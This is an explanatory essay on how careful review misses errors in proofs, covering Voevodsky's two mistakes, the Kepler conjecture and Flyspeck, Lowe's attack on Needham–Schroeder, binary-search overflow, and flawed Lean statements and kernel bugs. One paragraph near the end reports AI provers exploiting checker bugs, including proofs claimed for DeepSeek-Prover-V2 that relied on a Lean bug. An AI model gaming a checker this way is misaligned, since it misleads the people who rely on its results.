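Unlike entrants in underhanded-code contests, who set out to fool their readers, mathematicians who publish a proof nearly always believe it, but some of those proofs are wrong. Nobody has a reliable count of the errors that go unnoticed for years, but some examples are well known. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

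Expert reading failed in different ways in two more recent cases. Around 1990 Michael Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof of a false theorem, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem for 15 years after another mathematician announced a counterexample. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is true, but the twelve referees gave up after years of checking it.

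### A claim about shapes

Topologists often treat two shapes as the same if they can stretch, squash or shrink one into the other without tearing it. Such shapes have the same homotopy type. A solid ball has the same homotopy type as a point, because it can shrink to one, but a hollow sphere does not.

A mathematician can describe a homotopy type algebraically by listing the points of a shape, the paths between them, the ways of gradually sliding one path into another, the ways of sliding those slides into each other, and so on without end. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure with layers of this kind, in which every move can be reversed. Alexander Grothendieck proposed that ∞-groupoids and homotopy types contain the same information.

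Turning that idea into a theorem requires fixed rules for combining moves. Suppose a traveller has an hour to follow path a, then b, then c, and whenever they join two stretches they give each half of the time. If they join a to b and then add c, they spend 15 minutes on a, 15 on b and 30 on c. If they join b to c first, they spend 30 minutes on a instead. Both journeys follow the same route on different timetables. A strict ∞-groupoid treats them as equal, while a weak one keeps them distinct and records an adjustment that turns one into the other. The weak one then needs rules for how the adjustments fit together, and more rules for those, which makes weak structures much harder to work with.

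Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed in a paper that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every homotopy type, as long as a move and its reverse don't have to cancel exactly. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) observes that there would have been little reason to study weak structures if the claim had been true. Voevodsky dated the paper to 1989, and later mathematicians cite a version from 1991.

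### A sphere that did not fit

In the summer of 1997 Carlos Simpson, a mathematician at the University of Toulouse, sent a few people a note arguing that the theorem was false. His full paper, *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, followed in October 1998 and showed that no strict structure can describe the surface of an ordinary sphere.

Imagine a rubber band that starts as a single point on the sphere, stretches out, passes right over the surface and shrinks back to the point where it began. Call two such sweeps a and b. There are two ways to combine them, side by side (a ∘ b) or one after the other (a · b). In a strict structure, somebody who arranges four sweeps in a two-by-two grid can combine the rows first or the columns first and get exactly the same result:

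(a ∘ b) · (c ∘ d) = (a · c) ∘ (b · d)

This looks harmless. But let e be the sweep in which the band stays where it is, so that combining it with another sweep changes nothing. Then

a · b = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = a ∘ b

and also

a · b = (e ∘ a) · (b ∘ e) = (e · b) ∘ (a · e) = b ∘ a.

So a ∘ b and b ∘ a are equal, and the order makes no difference at all.

In an actual space the two orders are equivalent only in a looser sense, because the two sweeps can slide round each other until they have changed places. Two coins on a table can do this clockwise or anticlockwise. For sweeps over a sphere, no further sliding turns the clockwise swap into the anticlockwise one. A strict structure has an equation in place of these two swaps, so it cannot represent the difference between them.

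Grothendieck had already mentioned that strict structures were not enough, and Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had published a similar result in 1981. But Brown and Higgins assumed that every move cancels exactly with its reverse, and Kapranov and Voevodsky pointed out in their paper that their own work did not. A more recent result by Berger dropped the assumption, but it covered only the standard way of turning a strict structure into a space, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had built a different one.

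Simpson's argument applies to any way of doing this that preserves certain basic features called homotopy groups. If such a method produced the sphere, even without any detail above three dimensions, the sphere's surface would have a three-dimensional feature of a kind that a two-dimensional surface can't have. Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed in two intermediate results that their method preserved the homotopy groups. Simpson showed that if those results were correct, their final result was wrong.

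### Why Voevodsky went on believing it

Voevodsky told this story in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter. He and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. He may have meant the result of Brown and Higgins, since his and Kapranov's paper responded to that result. He remained sure that the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013, and the essay does not explain what changed his mind.

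Voevodsky blamed two things for the delay. One was that Simpson had not found the mistake in the original proof. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, Simpson concluded that there must be an error in one paper or the other. An author who had checked his own proof many times could easily suppose the error was in the other paper.

The other was reputation, since both Kapranov and Voevodsky were well known by 1998. Simpson's paper made other researchers doubt the theorem enough to stop using it, which kept the error from spreading into other people's work. But none of them confronted Kapranov or Voevodsky, so Voevodsky never had to defend the proof line by line to someone who thought it was wrong.

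Locating the mistake took much longer than showing that there was one. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that mathematicians largely accepted Simpson's paper, but that as far as he knew it was still unclear where Kapranov and Voevodsky's went wrong. Their proof had relied on pasting diagrams, which show how small moves fit together into one large one. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Henry concluded that they had underestimated how complicated these diagrams can be.

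Others had already suspected that the error was in the proof of Lemma 3.4, and Amar Hadzihasanovic then traced it to a single sentence there. The sentence, which begins "Therefore there exists a sequence", claims that a series of small permitted changes can always turn one arrangement of moves into another. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) gives an example where no such series exists. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that the main theorem is false.

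The paper still had some value. Simpson thought that its argument might well prove a slightly different theorem, in which only the move that does nothing obeys looser rules, and Henry has pursued that possibility. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue more generally in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable to mathematics. But this is little help to someone who needs to know whether the theorem is true.

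### A lemma that several seminars had studied

Voevodsky's other mistake is stronger evidence about reading, because we know that specialists studied the paper and relied on it. In 1992–93 he wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which became part of the foundation for motivic cohomology, a way of using algebra to study shapes defined by polynomial equations. He, Andrei Suslin and Eric Friedlander built on it partly to avoid depending on a lemma Spencer Bloch had published in 1986. Suslin had found a mistake in Bloch's proof soon after publication, and the repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

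From 1993 onwards, several groups of mathematicians worked through Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own research, and none of them noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was faulty and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated version that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

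This experience prompted Voevodsky's remark about how rarely mathematicians check a trusted author's work in detail. Members of a seminar usually want to learn a method so that they can use it, and they can do that while taking a routine-looking lemma on trust, particularly if the author is an expert and they are not. Deligne wanted to understand each step and would not move on until Voevodsky's explanation made sense to him.

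Nobody recorded how many hours reviewers spent on either paper. People at the seminars had no warning that the lemma was wrong. Anyone who had read Simpson after 1998 knew that either his paper or the ∞-groupoid paper contained a mistake, but we don't know how many people looked for it. Most of them probably had no reason to once they had stopped using the theorem.

In both cases, people found the errors by reasoning without a computer, so the errors were not beyond the ability of mathematicians in general to detect. Simpson worked from the theorem's consequences instead of reading through its proof, so he did not need to find the faulty sentence. The error in the lemma was found through something closer to ordinary reading, done more slowly and with the author present.

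More of the same checking would probably have found the faulty lemma eventually, but another seminar of the kind that had already passed it might not have helped much. It is harder to judge whether more checking would have found the ∞-groupoid error. Hadzihasanovic could pinpoint it confidently only after developing a new framework for such diagrams, and a reader in 1998 who shared Kapranov and Voevodsky's picture of them might have accepted the same sentence on every reading. Voevodsky himself seems to have come close to the limit of what he could find by rereading, since he knew about the objection for 15 years and still thought the proof was sound. But he may have spent very little of that time rereading it, so we can't be sure.

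The two mistakes led Voevodsky to begin checking his mathematics by computer. He named Simpson and Hales among the very few mathematicians who had kept trying to advance that approach around 2000.

### Stacking cannonballs

In a 1611 booklet, Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls pack most densely when stacked like cannonballs in a pyramid. This arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement fills more.

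To state it exactly, give every ball a radius of 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two centres are at least 2 apart. Then for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r has at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the centres inside it. One ball takes up 1/r³ of the container's volume, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The extra c/r allows for balls that stick out at the edge, and it shrinks towards zero as the container grows.

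This is hard to prove because infinitely many balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways. Hales and Ferguson first divided up space so that they only had to consider one ball and its near neighbours. Any arrangement denser than Kepler's would then produce a network of points and lines with certain properties, and a computer program listed all the networks that had them, more than 5,000 in total. For each network, a second program set up simplified equations and inequalities for the distances and angles, and showed that no real arrangement of balls could satisfy them. A third program proved nearly a thousand more complicated inequalities that the rest of the argument needed.

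For those inequalities the computer worked with ranges instead of single numbers, so that rounding could not hide an error. But ranges quickly become too wide. If x is between 2 and 3, then x − x is 0, but a program that treats the two x's as separate ranges can only place the answer between −1 and 1. It has to cut the range into smaller pieces and try again, sometimes a very large number of times. A referee could follow the method but could not repeat the calculation by hand.

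The proof was also very long. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describes it as 300 pages of text and the three programs. The code Hales used ran to more than 50,000 lines, according to Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*. Ferguson had separately written another 137,000, many of them copied from one place to another. By comparison, one computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, used fewer than 3,000 lines.

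At the rule-of-thumb pace of 100 lines an hour, someone would need about 1,870 hours to read all this, or most of a working year. At the Pvote reviewers' 12 minutes a line, it would take about 37,400 hours, or nearly 19 working years. The code was also unclear, because its authors had used many shortcuts, often without comments, to make it run in days instead of months. Some of the calculations cited in the text were hard to find on the website.

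### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 1953, his father, László Fejes Tóth, had worked out the first detailed strategy for proving the conjecture. He was also the first to suggest using a computer.

Mathematicians had some reason to be careful. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, also claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, and Hales published counterexamples to parts of his proof during a bitter dispute. Hales hoped this history would persuade the journal to act quickly, but the review took a long time.

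The referees did most of their work in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, over three years. They checked many individual claims and found each one essentially correct. Accounts of the review usually quote Fejes Tóth as reporting that the panel was 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after he and Ferguson submitted it, and the referees never certified it completely.

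The referees could reasonably be so confident and still refuse to certify the proof. Suppose exactly one of a thousand inequalities had been false, and they had tested a hundred chosen at random. There would have been a 90% chance that all hundred were true. But the single false inequality could leave room for an arrangement of balls that disproves the theorem.

The editors who published the full proof explained that it was hard for people to check every step reliably because the proof had many inequalities with little structure connecting them. In a more structured proof, an expert who understands the main idea can often see why a whole group of steps must work, but here understanding one inequality did little to help with the next. Weatherall and Wolfson discuss the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's proposed standard that an expert should become convinced of a proof's conclusion just by considering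 each of its steps. The Kepler proof could not meet this standard in practice, because no expert was going to consider them all.

The referees gave some parts of the proof very little attention. Hales and colleagues write that the referees made only "a passing glance" at the program that listed the networks, which had more than 2,000 lines. The *Annals* adopted a policy that its referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, and would instead look at what the authors had done to reduce the risk of error.

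### Checking the proof by computer

In January 2003, while still waiting for the referees, Hales announced a project to check his proof without them. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler" in order. It would use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only after deriving it from the basic axioms of mathematics one logical step at a time.

The main proof assistant, HOL Light, has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and a core of only a few hundred lines of code applies them. Everything else in the system has to go through this core, so a mistake elsewhere may stop a proof from working but shouldn't allow a false theorem through. The Flyspeck team wrote about half a million lines of proof instructions, far more than the original programs contained, but nobody had to read them all to trust the result. Specialists could concentrate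 on the core, which a separate project had checked formally.

This also let people who had never met share the work. Teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi proved different lemmas, and it did not matter who had proved a lemma or how well they understood the rest, as long as the computer accepted it. The referees, by contrast, had to rely on their own understanding and got tired.

Flyspeck took an estimated 20 work-years, or about 40,000 hours at 2,000 hours per work-year, compared with perhaps 18 hours to referee an ordinary paper. Not all of this was checking, because the team also had to build libraries of basic geometry and rewrite much of the proof. The final calculations finished in August 2014, after the inequalities alone had taken about 5,000 hours of processor time. A second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*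 (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the official account, appeared in a journal in 2017.

So the Kepler conjecture was true, as the referees had believed. People still had to confirm that the computer had proved the intended statement, because a computer-checked proof can be valid but prove a different statement.

### What the referees had missed

The original proof did have gaps. The most serious was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the proof. Hales and Ferguson assumed there that certain regions were simple polygons, whose edges meet only at the corners, and argued that this involved no loss of generality. Their argument was incomplete, and Hales and colleagues needed about 13 pages to complete it.

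Hales and his collaborators, not the computer, found this gap while writing a more explicit version of the proof for the computer to check later. Having to spell out every assumption was apparently enough to show that one of them lacked a full justification. The referees had read an argument that left more to the reader, and an expert can easily accept a phrase like "no loss of generality" without checking it.

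The team corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found a bug in the program that listed the networks, in a part that used symmetry to save time. When Hales ran the program for the original proof, it never reached the faulty lines, so the list was complete. But the bug left two networks out of an early draft of the revised proof. Someone who had checked only the program's output in 1998 would have been right to accept it, but would not have learned that the program was unsafe to reuse.

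Flyspeck checked a revised version of the proof the referees had seen. As Hales made the text more precise, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. The computer certified the theorem using this rebuilt proof. Strictly speaking, nobody has certified the 1998 proof, and Hales and colleagues say they therefore can't guarantee that it and its programs are free of errors.

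Nobody recorded the referees' hours either. If each of the twelve worked five hours a week for 40 weeks a year, which is a guess, they worked 7,200 hours over the three years. That is a huge amount for one proof, but less than a fifth of the time it would take to read the code at the Pvote pace. The referees had no particular reason to think the proof contained an error, although the problem's history and the method's novelty gave them plenty of reason to be cautious.

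More of the same checking could have found the gap in the main estimate, since people did find it without a computer. It might also have settled the rest of the proof in principle, because the referees were able to check each step. But the work was too slow to finish. It would have taken many more years, and the referees would have made mistakes of their own after reading so many similar steps.

### Shared belief and exhaustion

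The Kepler referees failed to certify a true theorem, and the proof had no fatal error for them to miss. They reported roughly how much they had left unchecked, which let the journal publish the proof with suitable caution and gave Hales a reason to start Flyspeck.

The mathematicians who studied Voevodsky's lemma had no such warning. They finished reading it, believed it, as its author did, and built on it. In 1998, most of them would presumably have said that the paper needed no more checking. When referees are exhausted, a journal can find new ones or use a computer. Satisfied readers are a much harder problem, because a journal can't distinguish them from readers of a correct proof.

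The same group of readers can know about one weakness in a proof and miss another. The worst gap in the Kepler proof turned out to be in the written argument, the part that mathematicians are best at reading. The panel had admitted that it could not verify all the calculations, so anyone deciding where to look next would naturally have started with those.

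## Correct proofs of the wrong statement: a login protocol, binary search and formal mathematics

Flyspeck left people to confirm that the computer had proved the right statement, a job that is easy to neglect. A login protocol from 1978 and a search routine from programming textbooks both had correctness proofs in which every step was valid. But each proof relied on an assumption that was not always true where people used the result.

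### Three messages between strangers

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) describes several ways for two people on different computers to each be sure who the other is, when an enemy may control the network between them. One used public-key encryption, then a recent idea, in which every user has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it.

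The full protocol has seven messages, and four of them only fetch public keys from a trusted server. If Alice (A) and Bob (B) already have each other's keys, three are left:

1. A → B: Na and A's name, encrypted with B's public key
2. B → A: Na and Nb, encrypted with A's public key
3. A → B: Nb, encrypted with B's public key

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob invent for this one conversation. When Na comes back in message 2, Alice knows that somebody has decrypted message 1, and only Bob could have done that. Bob reasons the same way about Alice when he gets Nb back. They can then prove who sent each later message by including the two numbers in it.

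Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could put a computer on every line and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. But they designed the protocol for "principals that choose to communicate securely" (a principal is a person or machine that takes part). In their design, the intruder was not someone Alice would choose to talk to.

They ended by warning that protocols like theirs were prone to very subtle errors that normal use would probably not reveal, and they asked other researchers to develop ways to verify such protocols.

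### A proof with fifteen assumptions

Needham helped to develop one. *A Logic of Authentication*, which he published with Burrows and Abadi in 1990, set out rules for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. For example, if Alice believes that Bob once said something, and that nobody could have said it before the present conversation, she may conclude that Bob still believes it.

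Their analysis of the public-key protocol starts from fifteen beliefs that Alice, Bob and the server hold. It ends with Alice and Bob each knowing the other's public key and holding a secret number. Each also believes that the other accepts this number as known only to the two of them.

Burrows and colleagues called two of the fifteen assumptions surprising, those that the public keys arriving from the server were up to date. An intruder could replay an old message from the server containing a key that someone had since stolen, a weakness other researchers had pointed out in 1981. But they accepted without comment the two assumptions listed just before these, that Na and Nb are secrets between Alice and Bob.

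The introduction also says that the logic is not meant to handle an untrustworthy principal, so anyone who read it could have known what the analysis left out.

### Lowe's attack

In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) allowed the intruder to be an ordinary user of the network. Suppose Alice decides to contact this intruder, Ivan.

1. Alice sends Ivan her nonce Na and her name, encrypted for Ivan, as the protocol requires.
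2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts the same contents for Bob and sends them on. Bob thinks that Alice wants to talk to him.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Ivan intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Ivan forwards it to Alice unchanged. She is expecting a message from Ivan that contains Na, and this one does.
5. Alice decrypts it and returns Nb to Ivan, encrypted for Ivan.
6. Ivan reads Nb, encrypts it for Bob and sends it.

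Bob has now completed the protocol with Ivan, whom he takes to be Alice. Ivan did not need to break any encryption, because Alice decrypted the one message he couldn't read. Ivan also knows both nonces. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can put them in a message asking Bob to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Ivan's.

The repair adds only Bob's name to message 2. If Ivan forwards that message, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and does not answer. Lowe pointed out that this follows a principle Abadi and Needham had published in 1994, that a message should name a principal explicitly if its meaning depends on who that principal is.

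Lowe's 1995 note doesn't mention using a tool, so Lowe may have found the attack without one. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described Alice, Bob and the intruder to FDR, a program that checks everything a small system can do against a specification of what it should do. FDR confirmed that Alice could be sure she was talking to Bob. It also found the attack, a sequence of messages after which Bob would accept a session with Alice although she had never tried to start one with him.

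FDR found no attack on the repaired version when Alice and Bob could each run the protocol once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Neither result covered weaknesses in the encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure when it uses standard encryption methods that are provably secure.

### Needham's objection

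Paulson (2022) writes in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by all this. The attack works only if Alice starts a conversation with a criminal, and the 1978 paper did not claim to protect people who did that. The assumption that an attacker might have an account on the network became standard only after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published their attacker model in 1983. Paulson accepts that the protocol is correct by its own criteria, but adds that almost nobody seems to have noticed what those criteria were.

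This is a fair defence of Needham and Schroeder, but a bank needs a protocol that still works when customers connect to a dishonest machine, as some eventually will. By the 1990s people wanted a stronger specification than the paper's.

Burrows and colleagues could imagine a dishonest correspondent. In the next section of their 1990 paper, they described an attack on a different protocol, part of a draft standard called X.509. The intruder gets Alice to start a conversation with them "by whatever means" and uses her reply to impersonate her to Bob. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding Bob's name to the last message. Both the attack and the fix closely resemble the ones in Lowe's note, which appeared five years later.

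They most likely found one attack and not the other because their proof failed for X.509. They looked for the reason when the logic would not give them the conclusion that the protocol's designers wanted. The proof for the Needham–Schroeder protocol went through, apart from the known problem with old keys, so they had nothing to investigate.

Paulson had a similar experience with one of his own proofs, for a protocol that could authenticate any number of people at once. To get round American export controls, its designers had replaced encryption with a simpler operation called exclusive-or. Paulson had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or and thought it rather silly, so he verified a version with ordinary encryption instead. The exclusive-or version turned out to be broken, since a single dishonest participant could obtain all the session keys from that run.

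### The middle of a very long list

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Two numbers, low and high, mark the ends of the part that is left. On each pass the program computes

mid = (low + high) / 2

and rounds down. If the entry at mid is too small, low becomes mid + 1. If it is too large, high becomes mid − 1. If it matches, the search is over.

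The textbook proof uses an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Here it is that if the item is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when low and high enclose the whole list. If the entry at mid is too small, so is every entry before it, because the list is sorted, and the program can discard them all. The same reasoning applies if the entry is too large. Each pass removes at least one entry, so the search has to end.

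According to an explanation in Communications of the ACM, the proof works with any rule that keeps mid within the range being searched, even if mid is not exactly in the middle, although always picking one end turns the method into a slow search through every entry. The usual formula qualifies because the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, is never below the smaller or above the larger.

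That is true of whole numbers in mathematics, but Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a search of a list with two billion entries has narrowed to a single position, so low and high are both 1,500,000,000. Their sum, 3,000,000,000, doesn't fit, so the computer in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296 and gets −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, which isn't a position in the list. A Java program stops with an error, and a C program may behave unpredictably.

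In *Programming Pearls* (1986), the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it, but it still had this fault. So did the version that Joshua Bloch, a former student of Bentley's, wrote for Java's standard library. Bloch said in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the library version had been in use for about nine years when it broke somebody's program and the user reported it to Sun, the company behind Java. The fault appears only in lists of more than about a billion entries, a size Bloch called inconceivable in the 1980s, so tests on the lists people used then could not have revealed it.

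One repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which never forms the large sum. With the numbers above, it gives 1,500,000,000 + 0. Bloch also suggested a formula for C. He corrected it in 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work. C leaves the result undefined when a sum of two ordinary integers is too large, so this formula had also relied on a false assumption about arithmetic.

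Bentley knew that the proof did not rule out run-time errors. In *Programming Pearls*, a set of notes on the book, the blogger selavy reproduces an exercise in which Bentley calls the proof "unfinished by some standards". It asks how the reader would show that the program is free of several run-time errors, including "word overflow", the error Bloch's user ran into.

After Bloch's post, programmers argued about whether the fault lay in binary search or in the integers, according to Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search*. The argument repeats Needham's objection, since the algorithm is correct for the numbers in the proof but the user's program still crashes.

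### Why checking the steps again finds nothing

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Someone who checks it line by line checks only whether the conclusion follows, and in Bentley's proof and the 1990 analysis of the protocol, it does. The detection rate for these flaws is therefore zero for a reviewer who only checks steps, because there is no faulty step to find. For the hard bug in Pvote, we would have to infer such a rate from a long run of failures.

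Reviewers do sometimes question assumptions. Suppose a reviewer spends 99 hours checking the steps of a proof and one hour checking whether its assumptions fit the real world. Only that one hour could reveal a flaw in the assumptions. If the reviewer works another 100 hours and divides them the same way, only one more hour could reveal it.

Questioning an assumption can expose a flaw quickly. Anyone who asks what happens when low + high is too big for the machine can work out the answer in a minute, and Lowe's whole attack fits into a three-page note. Thinking of the question is harder, particularly when nobody has written the assumption down. Burrows and colleagues listed their assumptions, but nobody stated the one behind binary search, because readers took the plus sign to mean ordinary addition. Even a written list contains only the assumptions its author has noticed. There is also no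 obvious point at which to stop looking for more, as there is when checking the steps of a proof.

### What the computer was asked to prove

A proof assistant can make some of these questions explicit. If Bentley had used one and defined low and high as 32-bit integers, it would have rejected the claim that mid always lies between them. But if he had defined them as integers with no size limit, it would have accepted the proof, and the Java program would still have crashed.

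*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example from pure mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Here the natural numbers are understood to start at 1. An AI system that allowed zero could produce a valid, computer-checked proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

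In the proof assistant Lean, the natural numbers do include zero. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An ordinary-looking formula may therefore not mean what the mathematician who wrote it intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks for such problems on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The collections held about 10,000 problems, counting copies and revised versions, and the checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless or duplicates. For 398, however, the computer confirmed the fault, for instance by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. Some other theorems had assumptions that contradicted each other, so a prover could derive anything from them.

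People wrote some of those collections quickly or with little review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, October 2026) is a better test of careful work. It describes an attempt to state the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean. The team wrote only the statements, by hand, over ten months. They reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and differences from the paper, then had AI models audit the statements three times.

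The audits found no mathematically significant problems in 32 of the 50. In 11, the formal statement was wrong. In the other seven, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true.

Most of the seven omissions are trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false as stated when n is 2, and requires n to be at least 3. Another, by Timothy Gowers and colleagues, holds only if a certain set is not empty. An expert would assume such conditions without noticing, which is probably why authors and referees overlooked them. Formalising the theorems exposed these assumptions because a computer-checked proof cannot rely on unstated conditions.

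The 11 faulty formal statements are more worrying, because reviewers were looking for exactly this kind of mistake and missed it in more than a fifth of the collection. Browning and colleagues fixed them all before releasing the dataset, and reported that no more had turned up since. By 2 October people had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50. A proof shows that a statement is true as written, but the statement could still be weaker than the one in the paper.

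They also report that FormalConjectures, a larger collection made up mostly of unsolved problems, had 3,604 formal statements by the same date. Its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to statements that did not have their intended meaning. Dividing corrections by statements gives 14 percent, but this is only a rough error rate, because one correction might cover several statements, one statement might need correcting twice, and nobody knows how many errors remain.

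### Bugs in the checkers

A proof checker is a program, and may accept a proof that is wrong. Lean, like the system behind Flyspeck, relies on a small core called the kernel to check every proof. In July 2026, Lean's developers had to release fixes for two kernel bugs within a week. Either bug would have let someone prove any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

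The second came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on 25 July, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The security site Openwall (2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected, which would mean the bug had been there since at least the first stable release in September 2023.

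Running Lean again would have given the same wrong answer each time. The natural precaution is to use a second checker that somebody else wrote. One called nanoda did not have this bug, but it accepted the disproof too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof could exploit the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time, and Kumar had shown how. In August the developers fixed another fault, which the two checkers seem to have shared. The Lean Language Reference says that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof in that case, but that a third checker, lean4lean, probably would not have.

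Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof because of a bug in how it split text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

A mathematician is unlikely to trigger most of these bugs by accident, because exploiting them takes a program written to deceive the kernel. AI provers are more likely to exploit them, since their developers often reward them for any proof that the checker accepts. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover released in 2025, depended on an earlier bug in Lean, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

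### A shorter thing to inspect

Supporters can fairly reply that formal proof is still a great improvement. The Kepler conjecture takes a few lines to state, and its formal proof runs to about half a million lines. A reader who trusts the checker needs to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) admits that both statements and checkers can be wrong, but argues that a formal proof is still much more likely to be correct, and easier to check, than a long and unfamiliar informal one.

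I think Boldt is right about this, and the checker bugs do little to weaken the case. A bug in a checker is a fault in a single program, which its developers can fix for everyone at once, whereas people have to find errors in statements one theorem at a time.

A short statement can also depend on long definitions. Browning and colleagues graded 207 papers by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they completed, 36 came from the easiest grade, where Lean's mathematical library already had every definition needed, and none came from the two hardest. So the 11 errors were mostly in the simpler cases. If a theorem's definitions would take a research project to write, a reader would have much more to check than a short statement.

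### Would more hours have helped?

Nobody recorded how many hours reviewers spent on any of these cases. The closest figure is the ten months Browning and colleagues spent writing their statements. The protocol was in print for 17 years before Lowe's attack. Thousands of students must have read the proof of binary search, but most of them, like the seminars that studied Voevodsky's lemma, were trying to learn the method rather than look for errors.

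The specialists had plenty of warning, but only of a general kind. Needham and Schroeder had said that such protocols were prone to subtle errors, and according to the opening of the 1990 paper, most published ones had flaws or redundancies. Bentley used to ask new doctoral students to write a binary search, and then showed them that most of their versions were wrong. People probably took these warnings to mean that they should check each step more carefully.

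A change in the assumptions about the intruder exposed the flaw in the protocol, and a crash exposed the bug in the binary search. AI auditors caught the errors in the *Annals* statements, and people working with AI models found several of the bugs in Lean. The auditors compared statements with papers, much as the human reviewers had, so those 11 errors are not evidence of a limit on what reading can find. A second team of mathematicians might well have found them.

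More checking of the same sort would not have exposed the other two flaws. The people involved were still capable of finding them, as the X.509 attack and Bentley's exercise show. With unlimited time, Burrows and colleagues would surely have asked at some point what happens if Alice talks to a crook, but nothing in the proof would have prompted the question.

Checking steps against fixed assumptions cannot reveal flaws in those assumptions, however good the reviewer is. A reviewer can get past this limit at any time by questioning the assumptions themselves, and no one had to learn new mathematics to find either flaw.

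## Flaws that years of expert review missed and an AI model found: OpenBSD, FFmpeg and HAWK

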